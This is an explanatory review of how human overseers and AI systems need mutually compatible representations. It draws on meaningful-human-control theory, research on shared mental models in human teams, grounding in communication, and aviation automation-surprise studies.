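# Shared and mutually compatible representations between human overseers and AI systems

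## The requirement and where it comes from

An overseer is a person who supervises an AI system and can intervene in what it does. The overseer relies on a picture of what the system is doing, what it can do and what it will probably do next. The system also relies on a picture of its task and surroundings, and sometimes of the overseer. Research on human control of AI calls these pictures representations. Two representations are mutually compatible if they lead to consistent expectations wherever the person and the system depend on each other, even if they differ in form and content. For example, a driver does not need to know how a car's object detector works, but the driver and the car must not each rely on the other to brake.

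*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists compatible representations as one of four properties a system needs for people to keep meaningful human control over it. "Meaningful" means, roughly, enough control that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what the system does.

A representation is whatever an agent uses to stand for a task, a situation or another agent. A person's representation is a belief, while a machine's may be a data structure, an activation pattern learned by a neural network, or an assumption that its designers built in without stating it. For example, a car that gives its driver two seconds' warning contains an assumption about how fast drivers react, even if its code never refers to drivers.

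A mental model is a person's internal account of how something works, which the person uses to explain and predict its behavior. *In Search of a Mental-Model-Like Concept for Group Level Modeling* (Kim, 2007) quotes Doyle and Ford's definition, which describes a mental model as fairly lasting, limited, and similar in structure to the system as the person perceives it. So a mental model can be clear and stable and still be wrong. Doyle and Ford also call mental models accessible, but Kim reports an opposing argument that nobody can observe one directly and that attempts to draw it out distort it.

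### Responsibility gaps

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, sort the ethical objections to these weapons into three kinds. First, robots of the near future may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. Second, some critics hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. Third, there may be a "responsibility gap" after a war crime or fatal accident, when it is difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible because no person chose the target.

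Article 36, a British campaigning organization, turned these concerns into the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but neither policy-makers nor engineers had a detailed account of what it required. Having a human somewhere in the process is clearly not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator helps cause the attack but has no real control over it. A law making the operator responsible anyway would not help much, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, and courts would struggle to convict someone who had none of them.

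States are still arguing about the principle. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide after that whether to make it binding. In response, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control."

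### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argued that for a person to be responsible for an ordinary action, the process leading to it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot go out does not meet the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

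The first becomes the **tracking condition**: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons turn. "Respond" has a fairly exact sense, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to establish whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two conditionals hold:

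- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, the system would not register any.

The same goes for reasons. If the commander's moral reasons were different, the system's behavior would be different to match.

Their example of a failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It labels new photographs correctly, but it does this by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures in its training set had snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The classifier therefore fails at tracking despite its good record, since tracking depends on what the system would do if the world were different.

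The second requirement becomes the **tracing condition**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but assume that the commanders will take the morally weighty decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. The two groups together meet the condition, but no single person does, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

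A system can meet both conditions without being good. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is plainly culpable.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count, and which ones. Later work separates proximal reasons, which sit close to a single action (brake now, send this reply), from distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. In its example, an agent handles the correspondence of a research-group leader. It has a sound reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend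 to arrive at short notice. The leader would reject that pattern on seeing it, because the agent tracked the proximal reasons well but missed a distal one, the leader's commitment to mentoring.

### The four properties

Tracking and tracing say what control consists in. They do not tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to close that distance with four properties:

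1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the AI agent stays inside it. An operational design domain, a term from car engineering, is the set of conditions under which an automated system can work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds what the system ought and ought not to do there.
2. People and AI agents have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the combined human-AI system and its context.
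3. The relevant people and AI agents have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI agent does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Two scenarios run through the paper. In one, a conditionally automated car keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, responds to other road users and can normally finish a whole trip unaided, a feature that the manufacturer stresses in its advertising. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when a visual alert and a loud sound demand it. The car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. (Constant supervision is the mark of Level 2 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, as George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful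 Human Control*, explain. "Conditional" automation is normally the name for Level 3, which asks less of the driver.)

In the other scenario, job candidates record answers to set questions, and an AI system scores them by relating their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the candidates who reach it. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer believes the method is less prone to discrimination than human screening.

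The driver may have seconds in which to notice a misunderstanding. The employer has weeks, but gets little that would reveal one.

### What the second property asks for

On the account of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, people and AI agents need some representation of each of the following:

- the tasks involved, and who has which role in them;
- the outcomes they are to bring about;
- the environment;
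- each other's abilities and limits, so that the AI system allows for the slowness and inattention of people, and people do not rely on the system for things it cannot do;
- the human reasons that the designers identified when they set out the moral domain.

How much detail each side needs depends on the case. The paper refers designers to coactive design, a method for working out what the parties must be able to observe and predict about each other. In hiring, competence is hard to define because words like "teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs, and people dispute their meanings. An employer may take a high teamwork score to mean that the candidate helps colleagues, when the score reflects a way of speaking that past managers happened to like.

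The last item on the list ties the property to moral responsibility, and it is also the least stable. Reasons change with time and setting, so both sides have to be able to update their representations. A driver in a hurry may discover that a passenger is carsick, and a smooth ride then matters more than a quick one. Roles can change even faster. In the paper's example of incompatibility, a driver believes that the car has control while the car's software assigns control to the driver, although either assignment would have been safe if the two had matched.

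People do much of this updating with each other in passing. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can delegate to an employee because the employee has absorbed the profession's norms and the organization's habits, and because the manager can ask "do you see why this matters" and correct the answer. They argue that none of these channels is reliably available with an AI agent. An agent may well answer the manager's question fluently, but the conversation is not guaranteed to change how it is disposed to act. They conclude that people have to state their distal reasons explicitly beforehand, in a form that the agent can track and that people can later inspect and revise.

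The second property directly supports tracking because a system cannot respond to a reason that nothing in it represents. The correspondence agent had no representation of the commitment to students, so no change in that commitment could have changed its behavior. Designers can reduce the set of reasons a system has to represent by changing its environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, for example, that a city could give automated cars separate lanes, so that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists never meets one. The system must still represent the reasons that remain.

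The second property is linked to tracing because nobody can properly answer for a system they misunderstand. The commanders who overestimated their weapon are the standard example. The property requires more than tracing does, because it covers the people who interact with the system in operation, including the driver. Tracing requires only one person, anywhere in the chain, to have the right understanding, so an engineer who accepts responsibility could satisfy it while the driver remained confused. The stricter requirement seems right when the driver must intervene, since the engineer's understanding is of no use at the moment of takeover.

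### Appropriate and compatible

The property has two requirements, and a system can meet either without the other. Each representation must be *appropriate*, meaning that it fits the world well enough for its purpose, and the human's and the AI's representations must be *mutually compatible*, meaning that they fit each other.

If the representations of the overseer and the AI system are compatible but not appropriate, the two share the same errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that many air crashes result from faulty sensor readings or wrong position data, which also mislead the humans' reasoning. If an autopilot steers by a wrong position and the crew's display shows the same wrong position, no mismatch between them will reveal the error before the accident. The same problem can develop more slowly in the hiring scenario. Suppose the firm's managers have for years marked down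 quiet employees as uncreative. The AI system learns this from their evaluations, its shortlists look sensible to those same managers, and the employer's confidence in it grows. A test that compared the overseer's expectations with the system's output would show excellent agreement. Exposing the error requires evidence that comes from neither the managers nor the system, such as data on how well quiet people do the job.

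In the reverse case, the human and the machine both have accurate representations of the road, but their plans conflict. Suppose a driver and an automated car approach two slow vehicles with a safe gap between them. The driver means to overtake both in one go, while the car is set to pull into the gap after the first. Either plan would work alone, but together they produce a struggle over the steering wheel. Drivers in the simulator study by George and colleagues complained of similar problems, such as a car that returned to its lane too early, although some of those maneuvers were also unsafe in themselves.

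The confusion over who has control also involves assumptions that are both incompatible and false. The driver may assume that the car is steering, while the car's system operates as if the driver is.

### How well supported the property is

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, ethnographers and designers, arrived at the four properties through what design theory calls abductive thinking. They started from a value they wanted (meaningful human control) and a principle that should deliver it (tracking and tracing), brainstormed ways to put the principle into practice, and grouped the ideas into themes. They regard each property as necessary, but the four together as still not sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and they offer no general threshold for how much is enough. The claim of necessity is a reasoned judgment about design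 rather than an experimental result. Evidence on whether compatible representations improve control, and how compatible they need to be, has to come from fields that studied the question for their own purposes, beginning with research on shared mental models in human teams.

Direct tests are few and recent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a study in which Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing criteria to 103 Tesla users and found gaps between what the users expected of the car and what it did. George and colleagues object that earlier interview studies did not ask questions designed to measure meaningful human control, and they wrote such questions for their own experiment. They had 24 people overtake traffic in a simulated car that set its own speed and either shared the steering with the driver or took turns steering. On every automated run, the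 car headed without warning toward a collision with a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to prevent it. Afterwards, the drivers rated whether the car had understood their intentions, whether they had understood the car, and whether they and the car had worked toward the same goal.

Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their forces on the wheel opposed the car's (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The researchers had predicted the same pattern for the other two ratings but did not find it. The study had 24 participants aged 23 to 36, all connected to one university, and the researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. They also point out that the car followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and had no model of the driver, so drivers who felt that it understood them were mistaken.

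## How much do team members need to share? Evidence from human teams

Expert teams often coordinate with very little talk. In an operating room, a nurse may hand over a clamp before the surgeon asks for it. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, psychologists who worked with military teams, noticed this around 1990. They suggested that team members hold similar mental models, so each can predict what the others will do and need. They developed the idea with Converse in 1993.

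A shared mental model is knowledge about the task and the team that members hold similarly enough to anticipate one another. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that an effective team shares four of them, which Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, describe as follows:

- the equipment model covers the technology that the team uses;
- the task model covers procedures, strategies, contingencies and conditions in the environment;
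- the team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and the ways members interact;
- the team model covers each other's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

Researchers usually combine the first two into a *taskwork* model and the last two into a *teamwork* model. The nurse needs both. She uses her taskwork model to predict that the surgeon will clamp a bleeding vessel, and her teamwork model to recognize that passing the clamp is her job. The surgeon must also expect her to pass it, or he will reach for it himself. If their expectations differ, they have to talk, which takes time. So the theory predicts that shared models help most when work is urgent and team members depend heavily on each other.

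These models cover much of what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people and AI agents to represent, such as tasks, roles, the environment and each other's abilities. They have no separate category for the moral reasons a system should respond to, so research on human teams is of little help with that part of the property.

### Do teams with shared models perform better?

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the theory with 56 pairs of undergraduates, who flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately filled in grids rating how closely ideas about the task and about the team were related, and the researchers compared the two students' answers with a network algorithm. Pairs with more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, worked together better and performed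 better. The researchers found that the better teamwork fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance.

Many more studies followed. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined the results of 65, covering 3,738 teams and about 18,000 people. It examined "team cognition", a broader term that covers shared mental models and other ways a team's knowledge can be organized. After correction for measurement error, team cognition had an average correlation of 0.38 with performance and 0.43 with the quality of teamwork, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Team cohesion and teamwork behavior together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised that to 18.4%.

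The effect is real but moderate, and its size depends on how researchers measure success. The correlation was 0.44 when people rated the team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used an objective score, perhaps partly because raters gave teams credit for seeming to think alike. Causation also runs in both directions, as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus acknowledge, because people who work together well come to see the work similarly.

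The prediction about urgent work held only in part. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared action teams, such as combat units, with decision-making teams, such as management groups. Similar or accurate models were more strongly related to the quality of teamwork in action teams (0.33 against 0.15), as the theory predicts, but less strongly related to performance (0.25 against 0.40). So compatible representations may matter as much to an employer with weeks to consider an AI system's shortlist as to a driver with seconds to take the wheel.

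How people organize their knowledge also matters. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a companion analysis of 23 studies, found that only measures of the structure of knowledge, such as which ideas a person connects, predicted the quality of teamwork, though measures without structure still predicted performance. An overseer who can recite a car's specifications may therefore still fail to connect heavy rain with a blinded camera and a sudden request to take over.

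### Similarity and accuracy

A team can agree and be wrong, so Lim and Klein measured similarity and accuracy separately. They studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers rated how closely 14 statements about equipment and procedures were related, two at a time, which made 91 pairs. They did the same for 14 statements about how team members work together. A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network that linked the statements the soldier saw as closely related. The similarity of two networks is:

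similarity = (links found in both networks) ÷ (links found in at least one of them)

For example, two networks of 18 links each, with 6 in common, contain 30 different links and score 6/30, or 0.2. Lim and Klein averaged these scores across all pairs in a team. To measure accuracy, they compared each soldier's network with the averaged network of three army captains.

Three weeks later, assessors rated the teams on six military tasks in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured. For taskwork models, performance correlated 0.29 with similarity and 0.42 with accuracy. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. After allowing for differences between the three battalions, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained a further 19% of the variance in performance, and each contributed independently.

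The average similarity within a team was only 0.20, although members had spent most of their time together for ten weeks. Experts can evidently have different models of the same job too, since the captains, whose judgment defined accuracy, had an average similarity to one another of 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork.

Lim and Klein expected similar mental models to help teams more when the models were accurate, and were surprised to find no such effect. Mathieu's group did find one in a 2005 laboratory study, where teams did best when they shared high-quality teamwork models, but quality alone made no significant difference. Two studies from 2000 reached opposite conclusions about accuracy. Part of the problem is that "accuracy" in this research means agreement with experts. For soldiers in the Singapore Army, the experts were captains with at least five years' service. A new AI system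 may have no such experts, and then its overseers can only check their models of it against its actual behavior.

### Different jobs, different knowledge

Team members with different jobs do not need identical knowledge. Suppose a design team has one expert on user interfaces and another on hardware. Neither has to learn the other's specialty, but each has to know when to consult the other and how far to rely on the answer. Psychologists call this a *transactive memory system*, in which knowledge is spread among the members and the members know who knows what. The idea goes back to Wegner in 1987.

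Researchers have tried to find out whether this matters more than holding the same knowledge. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the 2010 analysis with nearly twice as many studies and got a different answer. The table gives the corrected correlations from both analyses.

| | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
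|---|---|---|
| Studies | 65 | 128 |
| Teams | 3,738 | 4,943 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge, with teamwork quality | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Knowing who knows what, with teamwork quality | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge, with performance | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Knowing who knows what, with performance | 0.44 | 0.29 |

In the update, knowing who knows what was still more strongly related to teamwork, but having similar or accurate knowledge was more strongly related to performance. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's teams are more specialized and more widely scattered, and so depend more on a common understanding of what they are trying to do. They cannot test that explanation with their data. The comparison is also weak because few studies measure both kinds of knowledge in the same teams (only 4 of the original 65 did). We don't yet know which kind is more strongly related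 to performance, but both were positively related to it in both analyses.

An overseer and an AI system have very different jobs, so they probably need a shared understanding of only the goal, the current state of the work, who is responsible for what, and where each can be relied on. In the hiring scenario, the employer needs to know whose judgments the system learned from, but not how to calculate a candidate's score.

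### Common ground

People who start with compatible knowledge still have to make sure, from one moment to the next, that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this grounding. It adds to people's common ground, which is what they all know and know that they all know.

Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the *presentation* phase, one person says something, assuming that sufficient evidence from the other will show that it was understood. In the *acceptance* phase, the other person provides that evidence. In their example, Alan stumbles while asking Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the last few words with him and answers "no" only after he says "yeah". Alan has finished his question before she checks it, but he has no good evidence that she understands it until she begins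 to answer. His "yeah" is also a presentation that she has to accept, so one contribution can contain others.

People want more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes Don, who is to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and Michael's punctuality is not very important, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the arrangement.

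The medium affects how much time and effort it takes to show understanding. On the telephone, a listener can murmur "uh-huh" while the other person is still speaking. By email, the same acknowledgment requires a separate message and a wait, so people are more likely to leave it out. But email lets the writer revise a message before sending it and lets the reader go back to it later. No medium is best for everything, and people adjust how they establish common ground to what is easy in the medium they are using.

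The automated car from the first scenario presents its alerts but has hardly any acceptance phase, because it does not monitor the driver. A designer could make the car check for hands on the wheel, but this would be weak evidence that the driver understood the alert, because a driver can grab the wheel by reflex without knowing what the alarm was about. A better design would look for a response that only makes sense if the driver has understood, like Barbara's "no".

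### Conditions for joint activity

Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) extended the idea of common ground to automation. (This is not the Klein of the Singapore study.) They asked what a machine would have to do to be a "team player", and started from what people need in order to carry out any activity jointly:

- **A basic compact.** The parties agree, usually without saying so, to work toward a shared goal and to help prevent coordination from breaking down. A party that can no longer do its share lets the others know.
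- **Mutual predictability.** Each party can anticipate the others' actions well enough to plan its own.
- **Mutual directability.** Each party can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground.** The parties keep their shared knowledge up to date and repair it when it fails.

A machine cannot make an agreement in the way a colleague can, but its designers can make it behave as the compact requires. For example, a car can warn the driver well before it reaches the limits of its abilities, rather than disengaging at the limit and leaving the driver to discover the problem alone.

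The conditions can conflict. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a machine may become harder to predict when it adapts to its user. All four also require effort from everyone involved, so an AI system that explains every step could use up the attention its overseer needs for the work.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that AI agents now bring these old problems into work that spans many sessions. They also cite coactive design, which likewise requires that the parties be able to direct one another.

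### A rival account: cognition in the interaction

Cooke and colleagues (2013) think that researchers who study shared mental models are wrong to look for team cognition in members' individual knowledge. Their theory, interactive team cognition, has three main claims: team cognition is an activity rather than a store of knowledge, researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team, and it cannot be separated from its context. On this view, researchers who want to understand a control-room crew should watch whether information reaches the person who needs it in time and how the crew responds to unexpected events, rather than give each member a questionnaire and compare the answers.

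The evidence does not clearly favor either account. Mathieu and colleagues' result fits Cooke's theory fairly well, because the students' similar models helped them only through the way they worked together. The 2010 meta-analysis fits it less well, because team cognition improved the prediction of performance even after DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus controlled for teamwork behavior. A defender of Cooke's theory could reply that the usual measures of teamwork miss most of what happens in an interaction. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since people form expectations by working together and those expectations then guide their teamwork.

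A designer who accepts the shared-model account will teach overseers how the system works and then test what they believe about it. One who accepts the interactive account will instead concentrate on who receives which alert, when it arrives and whether they can respond to it. To test the team, this designer might disable a sensor or change the goal halfway through a task, and measure how quickly the person and the machine recover together. This test is attractive when one team member is a machine, because nobody has to find out what the machine's "mental model" is.

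Testing how well a person and a system interact is not enough by itself. A driver with two seconds to react has almost no time to interact with the car and must rely on what they already know. Smooth interaction can also conceal a shared error, such as a wrong position that misleads both the autopilot and the crew. A designer would do well to also test what the person and the system each know.

### Does this transfer to machines?

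Nearly all the evidence so far comes from teams of people, but researchers have easily applied its vocabulary to human-AI teams. For example, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides the shared mental model of people and machines into a task model and a team model, much as Mathieu's group did for people. Andrews and colleagues reviewed this work, covering definitions, measurement techniques and research gaps. Lindley and colleagues cite that review for the point that knowledge of the team must include what its AI agents can do, and they add that agents may need representations of their human collaborators.

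There is much less evidence that the effects also transfer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, found 133 empirical papers from 2007 to 2024 in which people worked with fairly autonomous agents. They describe the field as fragmented and say that many researchers chose their questions by intuition rather than theory. Chen and colleagues report that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues took place in laboratories.

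Some of the experiments that Lindley and colleagues cite are encouraging but inconclusive. Hanna and Richards (2018) studied people working with virtual agents and found that stronger shared mental models were associated with more trust and commitment. However, higher trust does not establish better performance, and people can trust a system they misunderstand. Li and colleagues (2026) built XSynth, a tool that represents each person's model as a graph and combines the graphs into one. Ten design teams reported stronger shared models when using it, but in that case AI was helping people understand one another. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents files describing the context of their work and found that the files raised costs without generally improving the agents' success, so giving AI a written account of what the team knows is apparently not enough.

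Some researchers doubt that transfer is possible at all. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) argues that autonomous systems cannot generate shared situation awareness with people, meaning a common understanding of what is happening and what will come next. The paper gives three reasons. Such systems lack "requisite variety", a range of responses as wide as the range of situations they face. They cannot reason about what would have happened under different circumstances. They also have no "algedonic" feedback, a signal like pain or pleasure that shows whether things are going badly or well.

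This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and its premises do not all apply equally to every machine. The second is plausible for a simple controller but hard to defend for current AI agents, which can compare alternative plans and explain what would have changed the result. The third may mark a real difference between people and machines, but it is unclear why coordination would depend on it. A driver and a car can make consistent predictions about who will brake even if the car feels nothing. So the argument may count against sharing awareness in the full human sense without ruling out compatible representations. Lindley and colleagues helpfully distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and the compatibility of people's and machines' observable behavior.

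Measurement is a harder problem. The human studies compared one person's model with another's, but few studies of human-AI teams have been able to elicit the machine's model. Lindley and colleagues also observe that most explanations of AI systems teach the person about the system, while the system keeps no model of the person. A language model, unlike an ordinary driving controller, can fill in Lim and Klein's questionnaire, but its ratings might have little to do with whatever determines its actions. Similarly, a fluent answer from Baum and colleagues' correspondence agent might not show how it will treat the next student.

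Researchers can get around the problem in two ways. They can write out the machine's representations of goals, roles and beliefs explicitly, as Scheutz and colleagues (2017) did for robots that work with people, and compare these with what the people believe. Or they can infer a mismatch from behavior. Seo and colleagues (2021) did this in simulated healthcare scenarios, using Bayesian inference to determine from team members' actions whether their mental models had diverged. But they had to specify in advance how the task worked and how each member would act under a given model, which is much harder for an AI agent whose developers cannot fully predict its behavior.

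## What goes wrong when models diverge: pilots and flight automation

Aviation has the best records of what happens when a person's picture of a machine stops matching what the machine does. Pilots of modern airliners mostly fly by entering targets into a flight management system, a group of linked computers that can control the aircraft from takeoff through landing. They intervene when the plan changes or something fails. They are well-trained overseers, but the automation still does things they don't expect.

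An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote the researcher Earl Wiener on the three most common questions in an automated cockpit: what is the automation doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth question, how the crew ever got into that mode.

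### Modes, and how pilots lose track of them

A mode is a machine setting that determines what an input does. Caps lock on a keyboard is a simple example. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height (Rosenkrans, *Autoflight Audit*, 2008). In "vertical speed" mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has chosen. In "level change" mode, the system prioritizes airspeed, so the aircraft may climb at a very different rate. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

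Mode confusion takes two forms. A crew may be wrong about which mode the system is in, or may know the mode but misunderstand how the system behaves in it. A clearer mode label would help only with the first form.

The incidents that pilots and investigators describe fall into patterns that are worth looking for in any automated system:

- The same entry has different meanings. In one airliner, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same there as a descent of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot had to check the mode to know which one the aircraft would follow.
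- The mode changes without a command. In 2007, a Boeing 737 flew through another aircraft's wake while turning to a new heading. The disturbance switched the system out of the mode that would have stopped the turn, and neither pilot noticed. They were about 70 degrees off course when air traffic control corrected them.
- A command has a side effect. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that moment, the selection also triggered a mode that put the engines at idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.
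- The display shows a state but not its consequences. One crew leveled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The display showed the point where the descent should begin, and all the right systems were on, but the aircraft flew past that point without descending. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots started the descent themselves.
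- The system stores an instruction without acting on it. Pilots sometimes entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would use it. Sarter and Woods compare this to speaking to a colleague, who would understand that a new target is a request to go there.
- The only warning is that something disappears. When a simulated aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway, two indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.
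- The person and the system act against each other. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Nagoya after its crew and its autopilot had taken conflicting actions.

Early automation changed modes only when its operator did something. Newer systems also change modes when they reach a target or when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Pilots can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing. They have to anticipate what the system will do, not just remember their own last command.

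### What pilots knew about the system

Sarter and Woods began their three-step study of the problem with a questionnaire for 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Those percentages may be too high for the whole airline, since pilots who had been surprised had more reason to reply. The respondents also described incidents, most often with vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer plans and flies climbs and descents. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell what it would do next. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

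Next, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the same aircraft in 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the routine procedures, but even in the last sessions many pilots did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. In an example of what psychologists call inert knowledge, a pilot could correctly describe how the autothrottle, which controls engine power, behaves in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this to an aborted one.

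In the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the kinds of problems they had found earlier. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with the routine tasks. The pilots did much worse on questions about less familiar situations.

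| Question | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during the takeoff run? | 5 |
| At what altitude does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave approach mode during the final descent? | 3 |

Answers to the first question show why such gaps matter. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles toward takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again. When describing the procedure, sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for. In a real emergency, some might have caught the throttles moving.

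One participant commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots overestimate their understanding because they rely on a few familiar methods and rarely meet a situation that exposes the gaps in their knowledge. If so, asking overseers whether they understand a system will miss some of the gaps in theirs. The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers from one airline who flew one type of aircraft.

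Other research suggests that announcing a mode change is not enough. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly marks each one.

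### How often it happens

Experiments like these cannot show how common surprises are, because the researchers choose the events. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) estimated their frequency by surveying 200 Dutch airline pilots, who had about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a deviation from the intended altitude or course. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

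At that rate, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have up to 3,000 surprises a year, nearly all of them harmless. There would be fewer separate events, since two pilots on the same flight may each count the same one. These figures include only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has evidence from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 incident reports and trained observers' data from 9,155 ordinary flights. Errors in selecting modes contributed to 27% of the accidents. In more than half, investigators found that the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning too detached from the flying to take over when they had to.

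The 27% amounts to about seven accidents. The group deliberately picked accidents that involved flight path management, so the figure is not a share of all airline accidents. The report is also not a fully independent check on Sarter and Woods, because both belonged to the group. According to the report, automation has also brought major improvements in safety, and pilots routinely prevent accidents. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, and crews usually dealt with it successfully.

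The way crews used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for their use of automation during climb and descent. Some airlines had pilots call out every mode change to prevent confusion, but the working group found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews. According to the observers' notes, the crews who avoided confusion knew more and briefed each other more thoroughly than the procedures required, so they could anticipate what a mode would do. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasized modes so heavily that pilots risked paying too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

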